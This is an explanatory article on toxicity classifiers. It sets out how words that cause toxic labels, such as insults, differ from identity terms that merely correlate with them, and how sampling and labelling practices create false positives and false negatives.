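# Words that cause toxicity labels and words that only correlate with them, and why each needs a different fix

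## What separates a word that makes a text toxic from one that only appears in toxic texts?

Toxicity classifiers are programs that score or label text by whether people would find it toxic, meaning rude, hateful or abusive. News sites and social platforms use them to hide comments or pass them to a moderator, and companies that build language models have used them to clean training data and to check what their models write. Developers train a classifier on many thousands of texts that people have already labelled, and it learns which words tend to go with the label "toxic".

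A word can be associated with the label "toxic" for different reasons. "Idiot" is a *causal word*. Calling someone an idiot is an insult, so removing or replacing the word would often change whether informed readers, people who know the language and the situation, judge the text toxic. "Gay" is a *correlated word*, which appears more often in texts labelled toxic but does not make them toxic. It is associated with the label mostly because people who write abuse often aim it at gay people, and it is inoffensive in "my gay neighbours are coming to dinner". Anyone repairing a classifier needs to know which kind of word they are dealing with, because a classifier that ignored "gay" would lose little accuracy, while one that ignored "idiot" would miss many insults.

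### Labels, scores and errors

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered for free since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and identifies 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will stop after December 31, 2026. Much of what researchers know about toxicity and single words comes from testing Perspective API or from the labelled comments that Jigsaw released.

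Toxicity labels come from crowd workers who judge comments against a definition. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that raters of a public set of 1.8 million forum comments chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Most comments had three to ten raters, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. Developers train models on these ratings to predict the chance that a person will find a comment toxic. If seven of ten raters call a comment toxic, the model is trained to predict 0.7.

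A toxicity label is an opinion that certain people gave under certain instructions, and those instructions did not quite match the public definition of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the definition requires both rudeness and a likely effect on readers, while the raters' guidelines require only one of them.

The finished classifier gives each new text a score between 0 and 1. Hartmann and colleagues warn against reading a score of 0.7 as "seven people in ten would object". Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix that no real forum resembles, and a higher score does not mean a worse insult or more agreement among raters. To act on the scores, a site picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it, which can produce two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a harmless text that the classifier flags, as happened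 with "I am a gay man" in Jigsaw's own early evaluations. A *false negative* is a toxic text that it fails to flag. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) note in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* that a platform that wants to avoid removing innocent comments may set the threshold high, while a service that wants to catch every abusive comment may set it low and accept more false positives.

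Changing the threshold can't fix a badly weighted word. Borkan and colleagues tested the first version of Perspective's toxicity model on simple sentences they had generated from templates. A harmless sentence with the word "homosexual" scored lower than a toxic sentence without it only 43 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Any threshold low enough to flag most of those toxic sentences would also have flagged many of the harmless ones.

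### How a word gets its weight

In an invented example, raters label 200 of 1,000 comments toxic. For simplicity, no comment contains both "gay" and "idiot".

| Comments containing | Number | Toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| "idiot" | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| neither word | 900 | 125 | 14% |
| all comments | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

One of the simplest classifiers is a logistic regression on a "bag of words", which ignores word order. It gives every word a number, adds the numbers of the words present to a fixed starting value, and turns the sum *s* into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training adjusts the numbers until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. If the classifier uses only these two words, the best fit is a starting value of −1.82, with +2.23 for "gay" and +4.02 for "idiot". The resulting scores match the shares in the table: 0.14 for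 a comment with neither word, 0.60 for one with "gay", and 0.90 for one with "idiot".

With a threshold of 0.5, this classifier flags all 100 comments that contain either word. Of these, 75 are toxic and 25 are false positives, including 20 that mention gay people harmlessly. The 125 toxic comments with neither word are false negatives. The fitting procedure could not take into account why a word and a label coincide, because the data record only that they do.

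The invented figures resemble real ones. In Borkan and colleagues' 1.8 million comments, 8 per cent of all comments were toxic, compared with 28 per cent of the 10,997 that raters had marked as referring to homosexuality. That is three and a half times the overall rate, close to the three times in the invented corpus. Borkan and colleagues write that, unless constrained, machine learning systems will often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels.

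A classifier that reads whole sentences can still rely on words that merely refer to groups. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) compared a logistic regression with BERT, a neural network in which each word in a sentence can change how the network represents the others. The researchers trained both on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, of which 2,027 were labeled "hate". The logistic regression's most heavily weighted words included 25 that name groups, such as "homosexual", "muslim" and "black". BERT can in principle learn that "black" signals hate only alongside certain other words. To test whether it had, the researchers masked words in many varied contexts and measured how far the hate score fell. "Jews", "islam", "homosexuality" and "muslim" were among the twenty most important words,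 along with plain slurs.

They then ran both classifiers on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the group words and, quotations aside, no hate speech. The logistic regression flagged about 24 per cent of them and BERT about 22 per cent, so BERT's ability to read context made almost no difference. The gap was larger after training on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and with a shorter list of ten words: BERT flagged 8 per cent of the articles and the logistic regression 33 per cent. How much a model uses context depends on how much the context helps it classify the training data.

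### Replacing the word, inserting the word

Both words in the invented corpus predict the label, so counting can't show which one makes a comment toxic. We can find out by intervening, which means changing one word, leaving the rest of the comment alone, and asking informed readers to judge it again. The altered comment is a *counterfactual*, a version of the text with one thing changed to test whether the label would change too.

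Suppose the readers replace "gay" with another fitting word in the 30 toxic comments that contain it, and 3 of the comments become harmless. Replacing "idiot" in the same way makes 36 of its 45 toxic comments harmless. The readers then insert each word into 100 harmless comments that lack it. Adding "gay" makes 2 of the comments toxic, while adding "idiot" makes 60 toxic.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, put such experiments into formulas, which they take over from earlier work on causation. Write Xᵢ for the word at one position in the text, X₋ᵢ for everything else in the text, and Y for the label. Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) is the counterfactual label, the one the text would have if the word at that position were xᵢ. The *probability of necessity* (PN) of the word xᵢ for the label y, in a given context, is

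PN(xᵢ, y | x₋ᵢ) = p( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y )

In words: given a text that has both the word and the label, how likely is the label to change when another word takes the first one's place? The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is

PS(xᵢ, y | x₋ᵢ) = p( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y )

Here the text has neither the word nor the label, and the question is how likely the label is to appear once the word goes in. Both formulas concern one text at a time. To describe a word in general, Joshi and colleagues average over contexts, which in the invented corpus means taking the share of comments that changed:

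| Word | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 3/30 = 0.10 | 2/100 = 0.02 |
| "idiot" | 36/45 = 0.80 | 60/100 = 0.60 |

None of the four values is 0 or 1, so each has exceptions. In a few comments, for example, "gay" is the insult. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) gives the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first uses a group's name as a term of contempt, so replacing the word changes whether the sentence is judged toxic. The same paper warns that requiring equal scores for such pairs can harm the more vulnerable group.

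Nine comments stay toxic after "idiot" is replaced, because they contain other insults or because the replacement was itself an insult. PN understates the effect of a word when other insults are present. In a comment with five insults, removing any one leaves the comment toxic, so each has a PN near zero there, although together they account for all of its toxicity. PS avoids this problem because it starts from harmless text. Another 40 harmless comments stay harmless when "idiot" is added, as in "I was an idiot to leave my umbrella on the train", which insults only its author.

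PN and PS also depend on the label. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) compares "I hate women" with "I hate oranges". If the label is "hate speech", which requires a protected group as its target, "women" is necessary because replacing it with "oranges" removes the hate speech. If the label is "toxic", a sentence calling gay people disgusting is still rude when "gay" is replaced with a word for some other set of people. The PN of 0.10 for "gay" is for the broader label. Under a hate speech label, its PN in the same comments would be much higher, but its PS would stay low, since merely mentioning gay people is neither toxic nor hate speech.

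Joshi and colleagues use the probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) to classify words and other features of a text. If both are low, the feature is irrelevant to the label. If PN is high and PS is low, a person needs the feature to label the text correctly but can't rely on it alone, and their standard example is "not". They define the *spuriousness* of a feature as 1 − PS, which gives 0.98 for "gay" and 0.40 even for "idiot". They concede that this definition may be too strict for language, because context can change the effect of almost any feature. Nejadgholi and colleagues avoid calling features that are necessary but not sufficient "spurious", because the word suggests that they are irrelevant. They study words of strong negative emotion, such as "disgusting", which can be what makes a sentence offensive when said of a minority but is harmless in a sentence that tells people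 to stop saying so. They tested three public classifiers on 140 hateful sentences and 140 harmless ones of these two types. All three flagged most sentences of both types over a wide range of thresholds, which shows that a classifier can rely too much on a causal word as well as on a correlated one.

Few measurements of PN exist. Joshi and colleagues estimated it for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They had a language model propose replacement words in a random sample of 20 examples and judged the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation words and 0 for a double exclamation mark that they had planted in the data. Twenty examples give a rough estimate at best, and none of them involved toxicity. The researchers add that knowledge of the subject is often enough to tell whether PN is high or low, which seems fair for "idiot"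 but less so for a slur that some speakers use among friends.

### A common source and a direct path

Joshi and colleagues use a causal diagram to explain why a word with a PN of 0.10 correlates with the label at all. The diagram has a common source, C, such as the person who wrote the text. Arrows run from C to every word, because what the writer has in mind shapes all of them. An arrow may or may not run from a word to the label, Y.

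This leaves two ways for a word and a label to be connected. On the direct path, word → label, the word itself influences the reader's judgement. On the indirect path, word ← common source → label, the same source influences both, so they occur together without the word affecting the label. In their example of the indirect path, a search engine returns favourable reviews of famous films, so "Titanic" occurs with praise in the data even though the title itself is not praise.

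In the invented corpus, the common source might be a writer's hostility toward a target. That hostility leads the writer to name the target, using "gay", and to add "sick" or "disgusting", which are the words raters object to. Replacing "gay" leaves those words in place. "Idiot" affects the label directly. It is also connected to the label indirectly, because an angry person who types "idiot" usually adds other insults. Joshi and colleagues stress that the direct and indirect connections often occur together.

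These figures allow a rough split of each word's association with toxicity into the part the word causes and the part that comes from the common source. Of the 950 comments that lack "gay", 170 are already toxic. With a PS of 0.02, adding the word to all 950 would make about 16 of the 780 harmless ones toxic, raising the toxic share from 18 to just under 20 per cent. Among comments whose writers used the word themselves, the share is 60 per cent, and nearly all of that excess comes from the common source. The same calculation for "idiot" raises the share from 16 to about 67 per cent, against an observed 90, so the word itself causes most of its association with the label and the common source accounts for the rest.

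### Causal in the text and causal in the model

The experiments so far have relied on human judgment, but many studies run the same experiments on a classifier and measure its output, which changes what "causal" means. A word is causal *in the text* if changing it changes what informed readers think, and causal *in the model* if changing it changes the classifier's score. A word that is causal in the model is a *learned cue*, whether or not the score should depend on it.

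The necessity and sufficiency scores of Balkır and colleagues are of this kind. Their formulas closely resemble those for PN and PS, but the outcome is a model's prediction. They mask words in a hateful sentence, fill the gaps with a language model they trained on harmless text, and run the results through the classifier. Necessity is the share of cases in which changing the word changes the prediction, and sufficiency is the share in which the prediction stays the same when other words change. For one classifier, which they trained on tweets labelled for hate speech, "women" had a necessity of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.29, while "Muslims" had 0.89 and 0.81. The same classifier flagged 2 per cent of neutral or friendly sentences about women and 78 per cent of those about Muslims. The word "Muslims" does not make "I live with two Muslims" hateful, so the 0.81 measures how the classifier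 treats the word, which its owners would want to know.

Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, use "causal" in the model's sense throughout. They start from words that are unusually frequent in tweets that Perspective API scored as toxic, and ask whether the word itself raises the score. If it does, they call the association causal. If the word merely sits among others that raise the score, they call it correlational. A separate question is whether one would *want* the word to raise the score, and this makes an association desirable or undesirable. Crossing the two gives four types, which they illustrate from India:

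| Word | Does it sway informed readers? | Does it raise the score? | Type in Ghosh and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bastard" | often | yes | causal, desirable | correct |
| "hindus" | rarely | yes | causal, undesirable | false positives |
| "indian" | rarely | no | correlational, undesirable | correct |
| "madarchod" | often | no | correlational, desirable | false negatives |

"Desirable" and "undesirable" describe whether a model should link a word to toxicity, not whether it does. "Indian" counts as undesirable even though the model handles it well and has not formed that link. "Madarchod", a Hindi term of abuse, counts as desirable even though the model fails to react to it. "Madarchod, let it go!" scored 0.10, while the same sentence with the English equivalent scored 0.97. The "indian" example is less clear-cut, because when Ghosh and colleagues grouped words by their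 measured effect on scores, "indian" landed in the same cluster as "hindu" and "muslim", whose members did push scores up.

The word "hindus" is causal in the model, because adding it raises the score, but only correlated with toxicity in the text, because readers still find abuse in an abusive tweet after the word is removed. A paper that calls "hindus" a causal feature and a paper that calls it a spurious one can therefore both be right. *Debiasing* covers any change to data, training or model meant to stop the model relying on an unwanted association. It amounts to making the model's column in the table agree with the readers' column. For "hindus" that means weakening a cue, but for "madarchod" it means teaching the model a cue it lacks.

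### Identity terms, slurs and swear words

Researchers can't run replacement experiments with human readers on every word, so they work with groups of words. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) divides the words that commonly trigger toxicity classifiers into three groups, based on how offensive the words themselves are. *Identity terms*, such as "gay", "female" or "Muslim", describe social groups and are mostly correlated words. *Slurs* also refer to social groups, but people usually understand them as attacks. They include reclaimed slurs such as "queer", which members of the targeted group use to express pride or closeness. *Swear words* are usually offensive but don't name a social group. "Idiot" is hardly a profanity, but it belongs in this group because it meets the same description. Words in this group are causal in an insult,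 but much less so when a speaker swears for emphasis or among friends.

The researchers analyzed each group of words in a collection of 86,000 English tweets, 32,000 of them toxic. They also trained a classifier on the collection and counted how many harmless tweets containing these words it flagged as toxic.

| Group | Share of test tweets with such a word | Correlation with the label "toxic" | Harmless tweets flagged |
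|---|---|---|---|
| Identity terms | 5% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Slurs | 4% | 0.26 | 86% |
| Swear words | 25% | 0.67 | 65% |

Swear words correlate with the toxicity label far more strongly than slurs do because they are more common, and a rare group of words cannot reach a high correlation however reliably it signals toxicity. The figures imply that roughly 98 per cent of tweets with a slur were toxic, compared with 93 per cent of those with a swear word, 47 per cent of those with an identity term, and 37 per cent of all tweets. The link between identity terms and toxicity is much weaker in this collection than in the forum comments of Borkan and colleagues, so the size of the problem with a word like "gay" varies a good deal from one dataset to the next.

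If 98 per cent of the tweets with a slur were toxic, only a dozen or so of the 553 such tweets in the test set were harmless, and the 86 per cent rate for slurs is calculated from those. The raters may also have labelled some harmless tweets as toxic, because they saw only the text and not who wrote it. They had little chance of recognising when a slur was used between friends.

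## How does each kind of association get into training data?

People write the texts that go into training data, researchers choose which ones to collect, and raters label them. Borkan and colleagues list a possible reason at each step why group names come to signal toxicity: the mix of people online, the selection of items, and the raters' own biases. It helps to know which step produced a link, because collecting more data weakens some links and reproduces others.

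### Attackers name their targets

The best-known count comes from Jigsaw. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, used 127,820 comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. They drew up a list of 51 identity terms and compared how often each one occurs in toxic comments with how often it occurs in all comments. They published the figures for thirteen of them:

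| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 3% | 0.50% | 6.0 |
| "queer" | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 |
| "homosexual" | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 |
| "lesbian" | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| "transgender" | 0.04% | 0.02% | 2.0 |
| "muslim" | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 |
| "white" | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| "islam" | 0.10% | 0.08% | 1.3 |
| "black" | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
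| "feminist" | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1.0 |
| "atheist" | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |
| "heterosexual" | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |
| "bisexual" | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3 |

About 9.6 per cent of all the comments were toxic, compared with roughly 58 per cent of the comments containing "gay", a ratio of six. This pattern does not hold for all identity terms. "Feminist" is no more common in toxic comments than elsewhere, and "bisexual" is less common in them, although the figure for "bisexual" is based on only about 38 comments. Abuse on Wikipedia targeted particular groups, and the classifier learned to associate the terms for those groups with toxicity.

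Dixon and colleagues used a convolutional neural network, which can take neighbouring words into account, so it could in principle have distinguished "I am a gay man" from an attack on gay men. They explain that it had too little data to learn the distinction. Training corrects a model where its predictions disagree with the labels, and judging from the figures, only about 270 harmless comments in the collection contained "gay". Toxic comments also tend to be short, so a short harmless sentence containing "gay" resembles them in two ways.

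How strongly the word signals toxicity depends partly on how people write and partly on how much abuse the collection holds. The odds of toxicity are the number of toxic comments for each harmless one, and they obey a simple rule:

odds(toxic | word) = odds(toxic) × p(word | toxic) / p(word | harmless)

The overall odds that a comment is toxic are 0.106. The word "gay" appears in 3 per cent of toxic comments and about 0.23 per cent of harmless ones, a ratio of about 13. Multiplying the overall odds by this ratio gives odds of 1.36 for comments containing "gay", which is the 58 per cent above. The ratio reflects how people on Wikipedia wrote, but the overall odds depend partly on how the data were collected. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, point out that the collectors raised the share of abuse by adding comments from users blocked for personal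 attacks. If 1 per cent of comments were toxic and people used "gay" in the same way, only about 11 per cent of the comments with the word would be toxic. Adding abuse to a dataset can therefore turn a usually harmless word into one that usually accompanies the label "toxic", even if the collectors never search for that word.

### Collecting by keyword and topic

People who build toxicity datasets add abusive posts because random samples contain so few. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. From these labels, the researchers estimate that 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful under Twitter's policy. At that rate, someone who wants 1,000 hateful tweets has to pay for labels on about 345,000 random ones.

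None of the six datasets that Wiegand and colleagues compare is a pure random sample. For three of them, the collectors started with a random sample and then raised its share of abuse, which Wiegand and colleagues call boosted random sampling. The collectors of the other three started from topics or search terms that tend to attract abuse. One of these three, a set of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy gathered with 17 search terms, was the most widely used dataset at the time. It contains many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and most of those are sexist.

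Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in each dataset by pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the ratio in the last column of the table above. In the Waseem tweets, the ten words most strongly associated with abuse were "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". In the tweets that Founta and colleagues collected by boosted random sampling, the top ten were all insults, swear words or slurs.

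They then trained a simple classifier on the Waseem tweets and gave it 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70 per cent of them, though at most 5 per cent were abusive.

A keyword search can make the words that appear alongside a search term look more toxic than they are. "Football" entered the Waseem data mainly through tweets that were there for some other reason, while the millions of ordinary tweets about football were left out. The search term itself need not be distorted in this way, because the search also returns its harmless uses. A few prolific users made the distortion worse. Two accounts wrote more than 70 per cent of the sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99 per cent of the racist ones, so a classifier could score well by recognising three people's habits.

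Such a classifier does well until someone tests it on other data. Wiegand and colleagues report F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier flags harmless posts or misses abusive ones:

| Trained on | Sampling | F1 on the same dataset | F1 on the five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | boosted random | 88 | 60–86 |
| Founta tweets | boosted random | 87 | 61–85 |
| Razavi (mixed sources) | boosted random | 83 | 60–73 |
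| Waseem tweets | topic | 81 | 53–62 |
| Warner (mixed sources) | topic | 72 | 49–62 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | topic | 70 | 56–69 |

The Waseem classifier lost at least 19 points on every other dataset it was tested on. Deleting 25 topic words such as "announcer" and "sport" from the data lowered its score on its own dataset by 6 points. The classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments and Founta tweets lost only about two to four points when tested on each other's datasets, but much more on the topic-sampled data.

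Some of these losses come from differences in what the datasets count as abuse and in the kind of text they contain, rather than from stray words. In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) review later experiments in which BERT models lost 2 to 30 points on unfamiliar datasets, and find no agreement on which property of the training data limits these losses. Some researchers credit a high share of abusive posts, while Wiegand and colleagues credit less biased sampling and more openly abusive wording.

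Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to isolate the effect of the sampling method by applying random and topic sampling to the same two large collections. They conclude that the source of the text can matter more than the way people sample from it. But sampling still made a difference on the Wikipedia comments, where F1 for the abusive class fell from 66 with random sampling to 52 with topic sampling. They also used a broad list of topics and did not examine which harmless words the classifiers had learned to associate with abuse. Their experiment is a good reason not to attribute every difference between datasets to sampling, but it does not refute the football result.

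Group names can correlate with hate speech labels even in datasets that were not collected by keyword search. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, chose four datasets whose collectors had used random or other less topic-focused sampling. The ten words most indicative of hate speech still included "gay" and "women" on Reddit, "jews", "islam" and "muslim" on Gab, and "black" and "jews" on Stormfront. Only the Founta tweets had no plain identity term in the top ten, which included "trump", "people" and the retweet mark "rt". *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) likewise describes over-reliance on identity terms as most common with keyword sampling but possible without it. This is unsurprising because hate speech by definition attacks a protected group, and the writer will often name that group however the post is collected.

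### What a pretrained model brings with it

Many classifiers start out as language models trained on huge amounts of web text. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) notes that such models pick up stereotyped associations from what people write online. A model could connect "Muslim" with violence before it is trained on any toxicity labels.

The evidence for this route in toxicity detection is indirect. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, asked general-purpose language models whether harmless comments were toxic. About half of the comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained no offensive term. The researchers then asked three models to imagine who might have written each comment and in what situation. The imagined scenarios featured debate, politics and conspiracy more for wrongly flagged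 comments than for comments the models did not flag. Putting a topic cue before a comment also changed how often the models flagged it. But companies tune such models for safety after the initial training, so the experiments cannot show whether the associations formed during that tuning or before it.

A classifier can learn to rely on the names of groups from toxicity labels alone. Kennedy and colleagues trained a logistic regression on labelled Gab posts with no pretraining, and it still came to rely on those names. Measuring what pretraining adds would require pretraining two otherwise identical models on different web text, then training both on the same labelled posts.

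### Why an insult comes to look sufficient

An insult such as "idiot" becomes associated with toxicity labels because raters call comments toxic for using it. But the way people collect data can teach a classifier that the word alone is enough to make a comment toxic.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, started from a list of terms that internet users had reported as hate speech. They searched Twitter for the terms, downloaded the histories of the 33,458 users they found, and drew about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three raters judged each tweet. By majority vote, 5 per cent were hate speech, 76 per cent were offensive but not hate speech, and only 16.6 per cent were neither. The tweets that the resulting classifier most confidently rated harmless had been collected because they contained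 listed words such as "bird" and "charlie", which are rarely used as slurs, so some of the few harmless tweets contained no real insult.

*Duluth at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2020) analyses another collection, in which "bitch" occurs in 61 offensive tweets and no harmless ones. A classifier can therefore label all 61 correctly from that word alone. But 61 tweets are too few to show that the word is never used harmlessly. If one use in forty were harmless, a sample of 61 would still contain no harmless uses about one time in five.

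Sampling from a list also leaves out abuse that uses none of the listed words. Most of the hateful tweets that Davidson and colleagues' classifier labeled harmless contained no slurs or curses. The writer of one claimed that only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to live in the United States, or to live at all. The classifier had learned to treat tweets with the listed words as offensive and tweets without them as safe. Davidson and colleagues recommend looking for hateful training examples that do not depend on particular keywords.

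Raters can strengthen the link further. Davidson and colleagues told their raters that a word alone, however offensive, does not make a tweet hate speech. Some raters seem to have skimmed, and a tweet that called curiosity a bitch was labeled hate speech. Such mistakes remove examples that could have taught the classifier exceptions to the link. Raters who misread a dialect make similar mistakes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) also cites evidence that raters with more racist beliefs are less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

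### How a weak correlation produces false positives

The tweets in which Zhou and colleagues found correlations of 0.67 for swear words, 0.26 for slurs and only 0.04 for identity terms were the Founta tweets. The last figure looks too small to worry about, but it is low partly because identity terms are uncommon, and a formula shows how much that matters. Write w for the share of texts with the word, t for the share of texts that are toxic, and t_w for the toxic share among texts with the word. The correlation is then

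r = (t_w − t) × √( w / (1 − w) ) / √( t(1 − t) )

The middle term shrinks as the word gets rarer. For "gay" in the Wikipedia comments, w is 0.005, t is 0.096 and t_w is about 0.58. The correlation is 0.12, although most comments with the word are toxic, and it could not exceed 0.22 even if all of them were. To score a comment that contains the word, a classifier needs something closer to t_w. It doesn't use the correlation, and the word's rarity in other texts makes no difference at that point.

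The figure of 0.04 is also an average over a list of terms. If Wikipedia is any guide, that list may contain words as different as "gay" and "bisexual", and averaging in the second can hide the result for the first.

The number of false positives also depends on how many harmless texts contain the word. In every 10,000 of the Founta tweets, about 500 contain an identity term, and some 265 of those are harmless. Zhou and colleagues' classifier flagged 10 per cent of these harmless tweets, which makes about 27 false positives. Slurs have a far stronger correlation with toxicity labels and a false positive rate of 86 per cent, but they produce only about 7 false positives because only about 8 harmless tweets in 10,000 contain one. Swear words produce over 100. Some of the 27 tweets might have been flagged for other reasons. The harm to people who mention a group depends on how often they do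 so harmlessly, and on an ordinary platform nearly all mentions are harmless. If 99 per cent of 10,000 mentions were harmless and the classifier kept its 10 per cent error rate, it would wrongly flag 990 of them and correctly flag at most 100.

Changing only the group's name is a more direct test. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, filled 333 sentence templates with the names of seven groups and compared each score with the median for its template. All the models they tested gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. The largest shift was 34 percentage points, for Black people, and came from a classifier that Zhou and colleagues had trained on Founta tweets with some labels altered to reduce bias. Because that classifier started from a pretrained model,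 the Founta data may not explain the whole shift, but the weak correlation in those data clearly did not prevent it.

### Which of these patterns are artefacts?

Researchers often call unwanted associations "artefacts", but they disagree about what the word covers. Ramponi and Tonelli use it for any word that strongly predicts the label, so they call "idiots" an "authentic" artefact and "muslim" a "spurious" one. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) does not count words in a hate speech lexicon as artefacts, because they do indicate toxicity. The narrower usage is more helpful here. Under it, a dataset artefact is a pattern that comes from how people collected or labelled the data, and we can test for one by collecting the data again in a different way.

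"Football" fails that test, since its link with abuse disappears in a random sample of tweets. "Idiot" passes, although the near-absence of harmless uses may be partly an artefact. "Gay" is a mixed case. Adding comments from blocked users made its link with abuse stronger than it was on Wikipedia at large, but a fresh random sample would probably still show the word more often in abuse than elsewhere, because people do attack gay people. That part of the link is real, but it doesn't make the word offensive, so whether a pattern is an artefact is a separate question from whether the word is causal.

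Whether a word's link to hate is real can also depend on the country. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled random samples of one day's tweets from several countries. Attacks on religious groups, mostly on Muslims, made up 41 per cent of the hate speech in the Indian sample, but the Kenyan sample contained none. A link between "Muslim" and hate would thus reflect a real pattern on Indian Twitter that day but would mislead a classifier in Kenya. The researchers also found that academic datasets emphasise different target groups from those that people most often attack. They give this as one reason detectors did much worse on their random samples than on academic datasets.

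Judging words one at a time can also be hard. Ramponi and Tonelli had two experienced annotators sort the 200 most predictive words and word fragments by whether they were potentially hateful and whether they referred to a minority. The annotators' agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.83 after they discussed their differences.

How an association got into the data determines what kind of new data would help. Wiegand and colleagues suggest that random tweets about football and sport would do much to repair the Waseem collection, because hardly any of them would be sexist. More random comments from the original forum would do less to weaken the link between "gay" and toxicity. They would undo the effect of the added abuse and give the classifier more examples to learn from, but the word would still be several times as common in toxic comments as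 in harmless ones. Collectors have to seek out harmless uses to break that link. Dixon and colleagues warn that finding and labelling enough of them on the forum could be "prohibitively expensive or impossible", since their rarity caused the problem, so the researchers took harmless text from Wikipedia articles instead.

For insults, the training data needs to include harmless uses instead, with enough context for raters to recognise them, along with abuse that contains no insult. A hate speech classifier also needs many examples of plain rudeness labelled as something other than hate. In their 2026 audit of Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues found that, of the 0.5 per cent of tweets that the best available classifiers scored as most hateful, an average of 38 per cent were profane or aggressive but attacked no protected group.

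## How can one tell which kind an association is?

Word counts alone can't show which kind an association is. Suppose the invented corpus had another 50 comments containing "clown", 30 of them toxic. The figures for "gay" are the same, so any statistic computed from them, such as a correlation or pointwise mutual information, would be the same for both words, although only "clown" is usually an insult. Real rankings also mix the two kinds, which is why Ramponi and Tonelli needed human annotators to sort theirs.

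Counts also describe only the data. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* points out that they can't show whether a trained model uses a word. The researchers masked single words in tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues and counted how often the model's prediction flipped. Masking "white" flipped 33.3 per cent of predictions, compared with 1.8 per cent for a random word. But the researchers had first excluded every word in a lexicon of hate speech, so people had already done part of the sorting by hand.

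Masking a word tests whether it affects the model's prediction. In *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021) looked instead for words that affect the text's correct label. They sorted words by hand, judging whether replacing each one would change the label, because the available automatic methods would each have added errors. Their experiments covered film reviews, book reviews and law school admissions. They left toxicity for later work, in which they expect to treat "gay", "straight", "black" and "white" as spurious.

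### Comparing sentences that nearly match

Asking readers to judge edited versions of thousands of sentences is expensive. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, looked instead for pairs of sentences in existing data that resemble an original and its edited version. If a word determines the label, the data should contain a very similar sentence that lacks the word and has the opposite label. In their film review data, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence and "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one. "Under the direction of spielberg" has a close match in "under the direction of kevin", but both sentences are positive. This suggests that "refreshing" is genuine evidence of a good review and "Spielberg" is not.

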